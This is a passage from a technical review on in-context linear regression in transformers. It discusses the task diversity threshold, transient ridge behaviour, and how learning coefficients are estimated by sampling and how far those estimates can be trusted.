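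When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks performed like dMMSE, with near-optimal loss on training tasks and poor predictions on new ones. With more tasks, their loss gradually moved toward ridge's. This might only mean that memorizing more tasks takes longer. If so, more data per task should bring a network closer to dMMSE at every $M$.

Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and then quadrupling the number of prompts per step. More data moved the networks toward dMMSE when there were up to $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ tasks, and toward ridge when there were $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ or more. The task diversity threshold is the point between these two values where the direction reverses. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. The movement toward ridge is surprising because training minimizes the loss on the $M$ tasks, and dMMSE has a lower loss on them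 than ridge does.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks above the threshold were still memorizing, only imprecisely. They built a blurred version of dMMSE that treats each training task as a small Gaussian cloud, but even with the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, it did worse on them than the transformers. A network trained on $2^{15}$ tasks also did as well as ridge on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a memorizing predictor should do badly.

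The threshold depends on the setup. For a smaller, four-layer network, it lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and it stayed there when the network trained on eight times as much data. With a larger network, it rose from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ as the dimension increased from 8 to 32. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold. Widening or deepening the small network raised it, but widening the main network had no effect, so limited capacity to store the tasks can only partly explain the threshold.

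The threshold can be consistent with the free energy formula, though the two seem to conflict. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss at every finite $M$, so if the network can represent it, it should win once there are enough data. But if ridge is the simpler solution, its posterior odds improve until $n$ equals the complexity gap divided by the loss gap, then worsen. In the earlier invented example, the simpler solution's odds improve up to 100 examples, and the switch comes at about 647. A network that moves toward ridge as data increase could be in the first phase, with the switch still far off. If the loss gap is tiny, eight times as much data may not be enough to reach the switch. Raventós and colleagues also mention that their learning rate declined during training, which makes late changes harder to observe.

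They also tested whether the two kinds of network lie in separate regions of weight space. They trained small transformers from the same initial weights on limited and unlimited tasks, averaged the weights of two networks, and measured the loss at this midpoint. With fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks, the midpoint had much higher loss than either network, which indicates a barrier on the straight line between them. With about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, the barrier was small. This supports treating ridge and the memorizing predictor as separate solutions, although a curved path with low loss could still connect them.

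### Error on new tasks falls, then rises

The threshold describes networks at the end of training, but Raventós and colleagues also followed their small transformers during training. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge shrank to a minimum, then grew as the network approached dMMSE. The minimum occurred at a step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled the time to reach it. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance kept shrinking for the whole run, even when the run lasted two million steps. They used this difference as further evidence for a threshold and did not ask why networks approach ridge before leaving it.

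Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, treated this temporary approach as a finding in its own right and called it forgetting. They trained networks the same size as Raventós and colleagues' main one on $2^1$ to $2^{20}$ tasks. During each run, they measured the error on the training tasks and on new tasks from the normal distribution. Moving from ridge to dMMSE makes predictions worse on new tasks but better on the training tasks, so the training loss alone could look like steady progress.

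| Training tasks $M$ | Error on new tasks during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never improves | Matches dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | Improves somewhat, then worsens | Matches dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to the level of ridge, then rises | Between ridge and dMMSE |
| 4,096 and above | Falls and stays low | Matches ridge |

The third row is the clearest case. At its lowest point, the network's error on new tasks equaled its error on training tasks and matched that of ridge regression. The network had therefore learned a method that works for any task, even when trained on as few as 128 tasks, and then partly lost that method. For 16 to 64 tasks, Panwar and colleagues describe a weaker rise and fall in their appendix but list this group in the main text as showing no forgetting.

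The boundary in the last row, 4,096 tasks, is well below the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 that Raventós and colleagues found for a network of the same size. Panwar and colleagues record what a network matches after 500,000 steps, so "no forgetting" means none by that step. Raventós and colleagues instead record the direction in which more data would move the network. A network trained on 8,192 tasks can match ridge closely at the end of a standard run and still drift away from it with more training.

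Carroll and colleagues later named the phenomenon transient ridge. It is a more useful test of the theory than the polygon runs, where accuracy and estimated complexity almost always rose together. In the regression task, a network has two well-defined methods available, and whether it uses one before the other depends on $M$, which the experimenter can set.

### Estimated complexity with unlimited tasks

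When every prompt brings a new task, ridge regression is the best possible predictor and no memorizing solution competes with it. Researchers can then track the learning coefficient while a network learns only ridge-like regression. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* with a two-layer transformer of 51,717 weights. The tasks had four dimensions, the prompts had up to eight examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. They trained the network for 500,000 steps with Adam, saved 190 checkpoints, and estimated the coefficient at each one with ten sampling chains of 5,000 steps.

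They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever it leveled off, which gave five stages. The table shows these stages for one run. Four other runs with different random seeds went through the same stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (squared error) | Change in $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
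| 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In the first stage, the network learns to ignore the examples and predict close to zero, which is the best guess knowing only that the average task is zero. Networks trained on a limited set of tasks similarly start by predicting with the average of their own $M$ tasks. In the second stage, the network begins to use the examples, and most of the drop in loss happens here. Up to this point, loss falls and estimated complexity rises, much like the opposing staircases of the polygon network.

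In stages 3 and 4, the estimate falls by 56.4, a third of what it had gained, while the loss continues to fall slightly. These two stages take up more than half the run. The network still improves on typical prompts, but its predictions get worse when the inputs are much larger than usual.

Hoogland and colleagues found that many of the network's weights were collapsing toward zero. The clearest case was in layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal signals and multiplies each one by a learned weight. In stage 3, a large share of these weights went to zero in the normalization layer just before the output. In stage 4, the collapse spread to earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention block (the part that combines information from different positions in the prompt). Some attention heads also ended up each attending to the same position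 regardless of the prompt's contents.

Such a collapse can lower the learning coefficient without changing the network's predictions. If a layer normalization weight and the constant added after it are both zero, the signal they produce no longer reaches the next layer. The weights that would have multiplied that signal can then take any value, so each becomes a flat direction and stops adding $1/2$ to $\lambda$. At $1/2$ each, a fall of 56.4 corresponds to about 113 newly flat directions, a small number in a network of this size.

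This explanation is plausible but unproven. The exact coefficient falls only if the weights reach exactly zero, and in several layers they became small but not very close to zero. The estimate can still fall, because a sampler that accepts small increases in loss may not distinguish a nearly flat direction from a flat one. Hoogland and colleagues also say they do not know whether the collapses account for the whole decline. In the abstract of the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they call their results "suggestive evidence" of a link between the coefficient and the network's development.

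The estimates at least measure something other than how sharply the loss curves. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the largest second derivatives of the loss. These declined from about step 20,000 to the end of stage 2, while $\hat\lambda$ was still rising, and increased from about step 120,000, while $\hat\lambda$ was falling. Only one of the four stage boundaries was visible in the second derivatives. But the network was usually not at a minimum of the loss when they estimated its coefficient, and they leave open why the estimates are stable away from a minimum.

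### Why a falling coefficient is a problem for the staircase picture

Stages 3 and 4 don't fit a steady progression from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, in which $\hat\lambda$ would rise whenever the loss fell. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the network is both simpler and more accurate at the end of stage 4 than at the end of stage 2. The leading terms of the free energy then favor the later weights at every sample size, so the formula doesn't explain why a run would pass through the earlier, more complex state first.

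Hoogland and colleagues similarly argue that the posterior's preference for lower $\lambda$ at equal loss could explain a drift toward collapsed weights, but they would not expect an ideal Bayesian learner to concentrate on the more complex solution first. They suggest that this happens because gradient training differs in some way from Bayesian inference. The collapse also happened without weight decay or any other explicit penalty, so something in the training process or the architecture must favor it. Larsson's predicted drift toward lower $\lambda$ is consistent with the collapse, but his analysis assumes uniform noise, which Adam does not provide.

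Hoogland and colleagues also saw the estimate decline in a two-layer language model, where it dropped by 1.57 in one of five stages after rising by 48.9 in the first two. The decline in the regression network is far larger. This larger decline complicates any comparison between ridge and the memorizing predictor, because the estimated complexity of a network that does ridge-like regression depends on how long it has trained. The method would look considerably more complex at step 40,000 than at step 320,000.

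### The puzzle in 2024

By 2024 it was clear that a transformer trained on a moderate number of tasks can approach ridge first and later move to the memorizing predictor. The later move makes sense because the memorizing predictor has lower loss on the training tasks, but this doesn't explain why the transformer approaches ridge first.

Panwar and colleagues speculate that networks approach ridge first because it is simpler. A normal distribution over tasks is smooth and easy to describe, while a list of several hundred tasks is full of detail, so the normal distribution may be easier to fit first. They make an exception for very short lists, which are arguably simpler still. This fits their finding that networks trained on two to eight tasks never approach ridge. However, they did not measure the simplicity of either solution. Even if a preference for simplicity explains why a network approaches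 ridge, the network's later move away from ridge still needs an explanation. Carroll and colleagues trace both questions to work by Singh and colleagues (2024) on transformers that classify examples, which can also lose an ability to learn from the prompt.

Some explanations don't involve complexity, for instance that the mechanism for using examples forms faster than the one for memorizing. An explanation based on the free energy would need simplicity to matter more, relative to accuracy, early in training than later. It would also need ridge to have a lower learning coefficient than the memorizing solution at the values of $M$ where ridge is transient, but not at the smallest values, where networks go straight to memorizing. Hoogland and colleagues' curve cannot settle this, because with unlimited tasks there is no memorizing solution to compare with ridge.

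## 2025: learning coefficients of the memorizing and generalizing regressors

In January 2025, Carroll and colleagues used the learning coefficient to measure how complex the two regression methods are. Panwar and colleagues had guessed that ridge comes first because it is simpler, and Carroll and colleagues turned this guess into a prediction that depends on the task diversity $M$.

### Twenty-four runs from the same initial weights

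Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks and, in one further run, on unlimited tasks. The tasks had eight dimensions, each prompt held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. Each run took 150,000 steps with 1,024 new prompts per step, or 153.6 million prompts. Raventós and colleagues had used nearly as many, but with a deeper, narrower network and twice the noise variance, so the thresholds in the two studies are not directly comparable.

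Every run started from the same initial weights, and each longer task list contained all the shorter ones. All the finite lists therefore shared a first task, so the networks could be compared on the same prompts. The learning rate rose during the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. This removes one doubt about the earlier experiments, whose declining learning rate could have hidden late changes.

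Carroll and colleagues tracked a network's progress by measuring its loss on new tasks. If this loss falls and then rises, the network is closest to ridge when the loss is lowest.

| Training tasks $M$ | Loss on new tasks during training | Step at which it is lowest | Predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest almost at the start | 0 to 40 | Memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway toward ridge, then rises | 1,360 and 1,860 | Memorizing |
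| 16 to 46 | Falls toward ridge, then rises | 2,570 to 3,300 | Memorizing |
| 64 to 128 | Falls toward ridge, then rises | 9,200 to 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Falls toward ridge, then rises partway | 24,900 and 29,700 | In between |
| 362 to 724 | Falls and stays near ridge | 28,300 to 39,900 | Ridge |
| 1,024 and above, or unlimited | Falls and stays near ridge | 138,000 to 150,000 | Ridge |

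The full transient ridge phenomenon occurs in networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were still changing when the runs stopped, since their training loss was falling very slowly.

The closest approach comes later in runs with more tasks. The step at which it occurs hardly changes between 16 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples between 46 and 64. In all the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, it falls within the first tenth of training, while the learning rate is still rising. The learning rate is almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so equal numbers of steps don't represent equal amounts of training.

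The boundary at 362 tasks is also less sharp than it looks. In the runs with 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its lowest point by step 39,900, at least 110,000 steps before training ended. With unlimited tasks, it was lowest at the last step. The three networks with limited tasks still matched ridge when training stopped, but they may have begun to drift slowly away from it.

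### Paths through the space of predictions

Two networks can make the same predictions with very different weights, so Carroll and colleagues compared runs by their predictions. They saved each run at 2,203 steps and gave every saved network the same 512 prompts from the shared task. Each network made 16 predictions per prompt, so it can be treated as a point with 8,192 coordinates, and a training run as a path through such points. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to all the paths together.

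The first direction follows the loss on the shared task, so it roughly shows how far training has progressed. The second separates ridge from the memorizing predictor, although Carroll and colleagues ran the analysis without either predictor and added both to the plot afterward. Predictions made after two to four examples contribute most to this direction. With few tasks, the paths led straight to the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, they bent toward ridge before reaching the memorizing predictor, and the bend grew with $M$. Above the threshold, they led to ridge and stayed there.

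The two directions together account for only 27.5% of the variation. Principal component analysis also turns purely random motion into smooth curves with turning points, so a bend alone is not evidence. Carroll and colleagues treat the bends as meaningful because they coincide with the low points of the loss on new tasks, which is measured separately.

### Three predicted cases

The free energy comparison depends on how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is and how much complexity it adds. Carroll and colleagues expected that as $M$ grows, the loss advantage would shrink and the added complexity would increase, since a longer list takes more to store.

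| Task diversity | Memorizing solution compared with ridge | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower $\lambda$ | Straight to the memorizing solution |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher $\lambda$ | Toward ridge first, then to the memorizing solution, later for larger $M$ |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher $\lambda$ | To ridge, with no departure before the run ends |

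The measurements would have contradicted the explanation if the memorizing solution had been more complex than ridge even for two tasks, or simpler than ridge for a hundred.

### Where the estimates cross

Carroll and colleagues calculated the losses of both predictors directly from their formulas. As expected, the gap between the two losses shrinks as $M$ grows, and each trained network's loss is close to that of the predictor it matches.

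The formulas have no learning coefficient, because $\lambda$ is defined for a particular network's weights. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated it for trained networks, using those trained on few tasks to represent the memorizing solution and the one trained on unlimited tasks to represent ridge. With very few tasks, the estimate is below ridge's value. It rises with the number of tasks $M$ and crosses ridge's value during the onset of transience, where runs begin to detour toward ridge. With many tasks, the networks match ridge and their estimates converge to its value.

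The crossing is the best evidence in the study because it links a property of the final weights to a detour in the first tenth of training, and it occurs at about the value of $M$ that the explanation requires. But any measure of complexity that grows with the length of the task list would cross ridge's value somewhere, so only the position of the crossing favors the learning coefficient over other such measures.

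The memorizing solution's estimated coefficient unexpectedly stopped rising above $M = 32$, even though a list of 128 tasks contains four times as many numbers as a list of 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks with longer lists only partly approximate the memorizing predictor. If so, the estimates describe a partial memorizer, and a complete one could have a higher coefficient.

The third case in the table remains untested. No network trained on 362 or more tasks ended up memorizing, so there is no memorizing solution in that range whose coefficient could be estimated. The claim that its $\lambda$ would be much higher than ridge's is an extrapolation from a curve that had already leveled off.

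The value for ridge is also problematic because it comes from the end of a 150,000-step run, whereas the runs with 16 to 128 tasks turned away from ridge between steps 2,570 and 14,700. If the estimate for ridge fell late in training, as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' smaller network, ridge was more complex during the competition than at the end. In that case, the crossing would move to a larger $M$, unless the memorizing solution was also more complex at that stage.

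The free energy formula assumes a local minimum, but ridge may not be one when $M$ is finite. When a network has no examples yet, it can lower its training loss slightly by guessing with the average training task instead of zero, and it can presumably make this change gradually. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that the solutions that guide training need not be the ones where it ends.

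### The coefficient during a run

Carroll and colleagues looked for the competition more directly by estimating the coefficient throughout each run. Except at very small $M$, the curves broadly resemble the one for unlimited tasks. They plateau early, perhaps while the network predicts without using the examples, and all later decline. Carroll and colleagues compare this decline with the one in Hoogland and colleagues' network, where many internal weights collapsed toward zero.

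For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the estimate jumps at about the time of the closest approach to ridge, as expected if the model moves from a simple solution to a more complex one. For larger intermediate values, the jump is weaker or absent, although the estimate stays above the curve for unlimited tasks to the end. In those runs, the closest approach happens near or during the general decline, which could hide a rise caused by memorizing. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding a way to prevent the collapse and then repeating the measurement.

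The within-run curves therefore support the explanation in only part of the range where transient ridge occurs. They also show that complexity can fall for reasons unrelated to the choice between the two methods.

### Three smaller transformers

Carroll and colleagues repeated the study with three smaller two-layer networks. One had a width of 128 and a single attention head per layer, another had the same width and four heads, and the third had a width of 256 and four heads. The main network had a width of 512 and four heads.

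All three showed transient ridge, and within the range of $M$ where it occurs, the closest approach to ridge came later for larger $M$. The final losses and estimated coefficients followed the same trends as in the main network. The task diversity threshold rose slightly with network size. Carroll and colleagues list a single random seed for the main network, so these runs are the chief evidence that the pattern repeats. They don't test whether it holds for other tasks or much deeper networks.

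### How much data should be enough

According to the free energy formula, the posterior should eventually shift from ridge to the memorizing solution at every finite $M$, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks still matched ridge when training ended. Chen and colleagues had sampled the posterior for the polygons, but Carroll and colleagues did not sample it for in-context regression, so nobody has observed which solution it favors here. The formula can still be used to calculate which solution the posterior should favor after 153.6 million sequences.

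At that $n$, $\log n / n$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so a difference of 100 in $\lambda$ can offset a loss difference of only $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. This loss is the negative log likelihood of a whole sequence, whereas Carroll and colleagues report squared error averaged over 16 predictions. Converting a difference in their loss to a difference in this one requires dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and multiplying by 16, which is a factor of 64. In their units, a difference of 100 in $\lambda$ can offset a loss difference of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

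The formulas for the two predictors give a minimum for the actual gap. For the first prediction, made without examples, ridge answers zero and the memorizing predictor uses the average of its $M$ tasks. Using the average lowers the squared error on that prediction by about $8/M$, or $0.5/M$ averaged over all 16 predictions. With 362 tasks that is 0.0014, about 7,000 times what a difference of 100 in $\lambda$ could offset. However, a network could gain this much without memorizing the list, by storing only the eight numbers of the average task.

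The last prediction is a better test. After 15 examples, ridge has an average squared error about 0.16 above the unavoidable noise. The memorizing predictor does better if the examples are enough to identify one task on its list. Its excess error is below 0.01 even with 32,768 tasks, according to a standard bound on the chance of confusing two tasks. The last position therefore adds at least 0.009 to the average loss gap, or 0.6 to the gap per sequence, for every finite list in the study.

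For ridge to stay ahead after 153.6 million sequences despite a gap of 0.6, the memorizing solution's coefficient would have to be almost five million higher than ridge's. But the coefficient at a minimum can be at most half the number of weights, which is about 1.3 million for this network. The neglected constants are unlikely to make up the difference, since a constant of ten million in ridge's favor would offset only 0.065 of the gap per sequence.

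If the network can represent the memorizing predictor accurately, no possible difference in complexity explains why it stays at ridge. With this much data, the memorizing solution's accuracy advantage is large on the scale of the formula at every $M$ in the study. The third predicted case, in which the formula favors ridge at high $M$, depends on that advantage being small.

### The timing of the successful cases

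The same arithmetic is a problem for the runs that fit the prediction. With 128 tasks, the predictions made after four to seven examples alone make the loss gap at least 0.5 in squared error, or 32 per sequence. Ridge does badly on these predictions because fewer than eight examples leave some directions of an eight-dimensional task undetermined, while the memorizing predictor can usually identify the task by then.

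With a gap of 32 per sequence, a difference of 5,000 in $\lambda$ would put the switch at about 1,100 sequences, or roughly one training batch. Even the largest possible difference would put it at about 550,000 sequences, near step 530. The network came closest to ridge at step 14,700, after 15 million sequences. The polygon runs had a similar mismatch, but they reused the same 1,000 examples. Every batch in this experiment contained new sequences, so repetition cannot be the cause of the mismatch here.

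Even if a training sequence counts for much less than a data point in the formula, as in a tempered posterior, a single conversion factor would have to fit all the runs. The 128-task network began to move away from ridge after 15 million sequences, while the 362-task network was still at ridge after ten times as many. The loss gap shrinks only slowly between these two values of $M$, because one example rules out most of the tasks on a list: the answers in a prompt have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the noise only 0.35. Identifying the right task on a list four times as long therefore takes less than one extra example.

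The complexity gap would therefore have to be several times as large at 362 tasks as at 128. It would also have to grow about fourfold between 32 and 128 tasks, where the closest approach moves from step 3,180 to step 14,700, but the estimates level off over that range. They support the order in which the model approaches the two solutions at intermediate $M$, but not the timing of the transition between them.

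### Why training might stay at ridge

Carroll and colleagues discuss four possible reasons for the threshold and do not settle on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of plasticity (the network's ability to keep changing), and a basic difference between gradient training and Bayesian learning.

A memorizing solution can compete only if the network can represent a version of it that is more accurate than ridge. For capacity to explain the threshold, the network would have to become unable to do this at around 256 tasks. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, because 362 tasks amount to 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights. Comparing the examples with every task on the list may be harder. But if each task needed its own hidden units, reducing the width from 512 to 128 should have lowered the threshold about fourfold, and it fell only slightly.

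Evidence for a capacity limit comes from a related task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network could memorize the training chains or generalize by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence in its prompt. With an intermediate number of training chains, the network generalized first and memorized later, much as in transient ridge.

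The generalizing phase grew longer as the number of chains approached an upper threshold, with its length roughly proportional to the inverse square of the remaining distance. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues found signs that the network could not reliably store and retrieve any of the chains, and they hypothesize that it would generalize indefinitely. If regression works the same way, capacity and training time are not separate explanations, because a network just below its capacity limit would need an extremely long run to switch from generalizing to memorizing.

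Insufficient training alone explains the evidence less well. Carroll and colleagues point out that models near the threshold come closest to ridge well before the end of the run. With 256 tasks, this happened at step 29,700, with four-fifths of the training still to go, yet the switch was still incomplete at the end.

The longer runs by Raventós and colleagues are also evidence against a simple delay. At the rate they measured in their small network, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tasks should only double the time of closest approach. But above the threshold, the networks were still moving closer to ridge after two million steps. These runs do not rule out a switch that becomes dramatically slower near the threshold, as in the Markov chain experiments.

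Carroll and colleagues base the plasticity explanation on timing. As $M$ increases, the network comes closest to ridge later in training, and near the threshold this point begins to overlap with the general decline in the estimated learning coefficients. If weights collapse toward zero during that decline, the network may lose the parts it would need to build a memorizing solution. Nobody directly tested whether these networks could still change.

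Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Temporal Task Diversity*, though they designed their experiment for another purpose. They trained eight-layer transformers on task lists that changed during training. In one version, every task moved a little at each step, and in another, they replaced tasks at random times. Faster change lowered the task diversity threshold. Below this new threshold, the networks kept updating what they had memorized, and their predictions followed the current list for hundreds of thousands of steps.

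A long run therefore does not by itself stop a transformer from memorizing new tasks. But these networks had been memorizing tasks since early in training, so they never had to switch away from ridge regression late in a run. Their constantly changing data may also have kept them adaptable.

The same experiment bears more directly on whether training resembles Bayesian learning. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of the data. Over a long run, the changing lists together cover the normal distribution of tasks, so a Bayesian learner with a fixed set of candidate solutions should eventually favor ridge. Many networks followed the current list instead, so Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues rule out this form of Bayesian selection as an explanation. They consider whether the network may respond only to the variety of tasks it has seen recently, or whether training may favor solutions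 that do not need constant relearning. Their data do not distinguish between these two explanations.

This argument does not apply when the list is fixed, because the order of the data then carries no information. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues also saw some networks move briefly toward ridge early in training before memorizing, so transient ridge can occur even where the Bayesian account fails.

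After 153.6 million sequences, the formula favors an accurate memorizing solution at every finite $M$, provided that the network can represent one. Of the four explanations, only a capacity limit would therefore allow the posterior to stay at ridge as well. Too little training and lost plasticity are two specific ways in which gradient training could depart from the posterior. Starting a run from a network that has already memorized its tasks could separate these possibilities, for instance by gradually adding tasks to the 128-task network's list until it has 362. If the network kept a clearly lower loss than ridge, capacity could not explain the threshold. Carroll and colleagues do not report such a run.

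## How far the estimated coefficients can be trusted

The estimated coefficients for the pentagon and the hexagon can be compared with derived values. Nobody has derived a coefficient for the regression transformers, so the claim that memorizing is simpler than ridge regression for short task lists and more complex for longer ones depends entirely on estimates from sampling.

Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps from each network they measured. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain as burn-in, the period in which the chain spreads out from its starting point, and averaged the loss over the other 1,500. The step size was 0.00005, the strength of the pull toward the starting weights was $\gamma = 0.01$, and $n\beta$ was 30. The product $n\beta$ multiplies the loss in the sampled distribution, so it acts like a number of data points, and a low value corresponds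 to a high temperature. The coefficient $\lambda$ is defined in the limit where the tolerance shrinks to zero, and each of these settings affects how far the estimate is from that limit.

### Step size and chain length

Take one direction in which the loss rises as $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta n\beta h/2$ and adds noise of variance $\eta$. If we ignore the pull, after $t$ steps this direction contributes approximately

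$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta n\beta h t}}{1-\eta n\beta h/4}$$

to the estimate. The correct contribution is $1/2$. A chain that is too short makes the numerator less than 1, and a step that is too large makes the denominator less than 1. When $\eta n\beta h$ reaches 4, the chain diverges. With the regression study's settings, the contributions at the end of a chain are:

| Curvature $h$ | Contribution after 4,000 steps |
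|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |

Estimates from these chains include almost the correct contribution from directions with curvature between about 1 and 100, but very little from the directions with the least curvature. A direction with curvature 0.01 still adds a full $1/2$ to the true coefficient, because it is not flat.

Carroll and colleagues chose the step size and $n\beta$ by trying a grid of values on a few networks. They looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changed, took the largest $n\beta$ that gave such a range, and then took the largest step size in it. A stable range shows that the chains sample the steeper directions well. It would not reveal a failure to explore very gentle directions, because the trial chains had only 1,500 steps and could not have explored those directions at any step size in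 the range.

### The pull toward the starting weights

The pull has to be weak enough for the chain to explore the region around a solution and strong enough to keep it out of neighboring ones, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) puts the requirement. The pull lowers the estimate, as in the bowl example, and a direction of curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

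once the chain has settled.

In the regression study, the chains stayed near their starting points because they were short. The pull was too weak to have a noticeable effect. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a weight in a flat direction would take millions of steps to spread over its eventual distance of about 10, and in 4,000 steps it moves by about 0.45.

Some studies of language models use settings at the opposite extreme. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives $\gamma = 300$, $n\beta = 10$ and chains of 100 steps for Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights. With these values, a direction of curvature 30 contributes at most a quarter to the estimate instead of a half.

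*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume directly from a small number of samples, without using the pull or relying on the unproved conjecture behind it. The method also works at weights far from a minimum. But it gives the volume at a chosen tolerance, and that volume depends on the coordinates, while the free energy formula uses the exponent.

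### How an escape produces a negative estimate

The estimator subtracts the loss at the starting weights from the average loss along the chain. Suppose a chain starts at a solution with coefficient $\lambda$ and spends a fraction $f$ of its samples at another solution, whose coefficient is $\lambda'$ and whose loss is lower by $\Delta L$. The estimate is then about

$$\hat\lambda \approx (1-f)\,\lambda + f\,(\lambda' - n\beta\,\Delta L).$$

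For a chain that starts at the pentagon and escapes to the hexagon, $\lambda = 7$, $\lambda' = 8.5$ and $\Delta L = 0.02055$ in squared error. With Chen and colleagues' $n\beta$ of about 587, the last term, $n\beta\,\Delta L$, is about 12.1. A chain that moves to the hexagon immediately gives an estimate of $8.5 - 12.1 = -3.6$.

The estimate is negative only if the chain spends more than two thirds of its samples at the hexagon. If it spends a fifth of them there, the estimate is 4.9, which looks reasonable for a simpler solution. If the sampler used half the squared error, the estimate is positive (2.5) even after a complete escape. A negative estimate proves that something went wrong, but the chain can also escape without producing one.

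Starting weights that are not at a minimum cause the same kind of error. If the starting loss exceeds the loss at the nearest minimum by $\delta$, the estimate is too low by $n\beta\,\delta$. An excess of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 5.9 when $n\beta = 587$ and by 0.3 when $n\beta = 30$. This smaller error is one practical advantage of sampling at a high temperature, especially for networks measured partway through training.

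### What a coefficient at finite temperature measures

A high temperature also changes what the estimator measures. Consider a single weight with the loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$. Very close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so $\lambda = 1/2$. But at $n\beta = 30$ a typical sample is about 0.24 away from zero, where the quartic term is almost six times as large as the quadratic one. Even a perfect sampler then gives an estimate of 0.26, close to the value of $1/4$ for a purely quartic loss. At $n\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$ it gives 0.49. At any temperature, features that change the loss by much less than $1/(n\beta)$ have little effect on the estimate.

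Chen and Murfet develop this idea for models of text. They decompose the data into patterns called modes and rank them by strength. In their simplest example, a mode is a pair of consecutive words or word fragments, and its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, removing the weak modes from the data barely changes the estimated coefficient. The estimate then reflects a simplified version of the data, and raising $n\beta$ adds rarer patterns to that version.

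This may explain why estimates can be stable for networks that are not at a minimum of their loss, a question Hoogland and colleagues left open. Such a network could be at a minimum of the simplified loss, which includes only the patterns it has learned so far. Chen and Murfet write that they do not completely resolve the question.

Their theorem requires the pull $\gamma$ to be larger than $n\beta$ times the steepest curvature, which is hard to meet. The formula for the pull implies that every direction then contributes less than $1/4$ instead of $1/2$. The Pythia settings meet the condition only if no curvature exceeds 30, but Chen and Murfet cite a maximum of 150 for a small trained image classifier. In the regression study the limit would be 0.0003, so the theorem doesn't cover that study. The one-weight example shows, however, that the effect of temperature doesn't depend on the theorem.

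### The temperature in the regression study

The recommended value of $n\beta$ is $n/\log n$, or about 8 million for 153.6 million training sequences. Carroll and colleagues used 30, which would suit a data set of about 150 examples. The gap is even larger in the units of the free energy formula, where loss differences are 64 times as large and $n\beta$ is therefore only 0.47. The chains therefore sample roughly the weights that a Bayesian learner would still consider plausible after seeing half a sequence.

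Chen and Murfet note that Watanabe's theorem holds for $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$ with any fixed $\beta_0$, and that researchers often choose a higher temperature because the sampler behaves better. But the theorem describes a limit in which $n\beta$ grows without bound, so it gives no guarantee at $n\beta = 30$.

The high sampling temperature, rather than incomplete memorization, may explain why the memorizing solution's estimated coefficient stopped rising above 32 tasks. Suppose a network has memorized all $M$ tasks, and forgetting one of them adds about 1 to the squared error on that task's prompts. The average loss then rises by $1/M$, and the exponent in the sampled distribution changes by $30/M$. This change is 3.75 with 8 tasks, so the sampler rarely visits such weights, but only 0.23 with 128 tasks, so it visits them freely. Once $M$ passes about 30, each additional task would therefore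 add less to the estimate than the one before, even if the network had memorized all of them.

The assumed loss gap of 1 is rough, but it is the right order of magnitude, since the actual gap between the two predictors is at least 0.5 at 128 tasks. Measuring the same networks at several values of $n\beta$ could distinguish between the two explanations. If the temperature is responsible, the estimates should level off at a larger $M$ when $n\beta$ is higher.

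### Tests against known values

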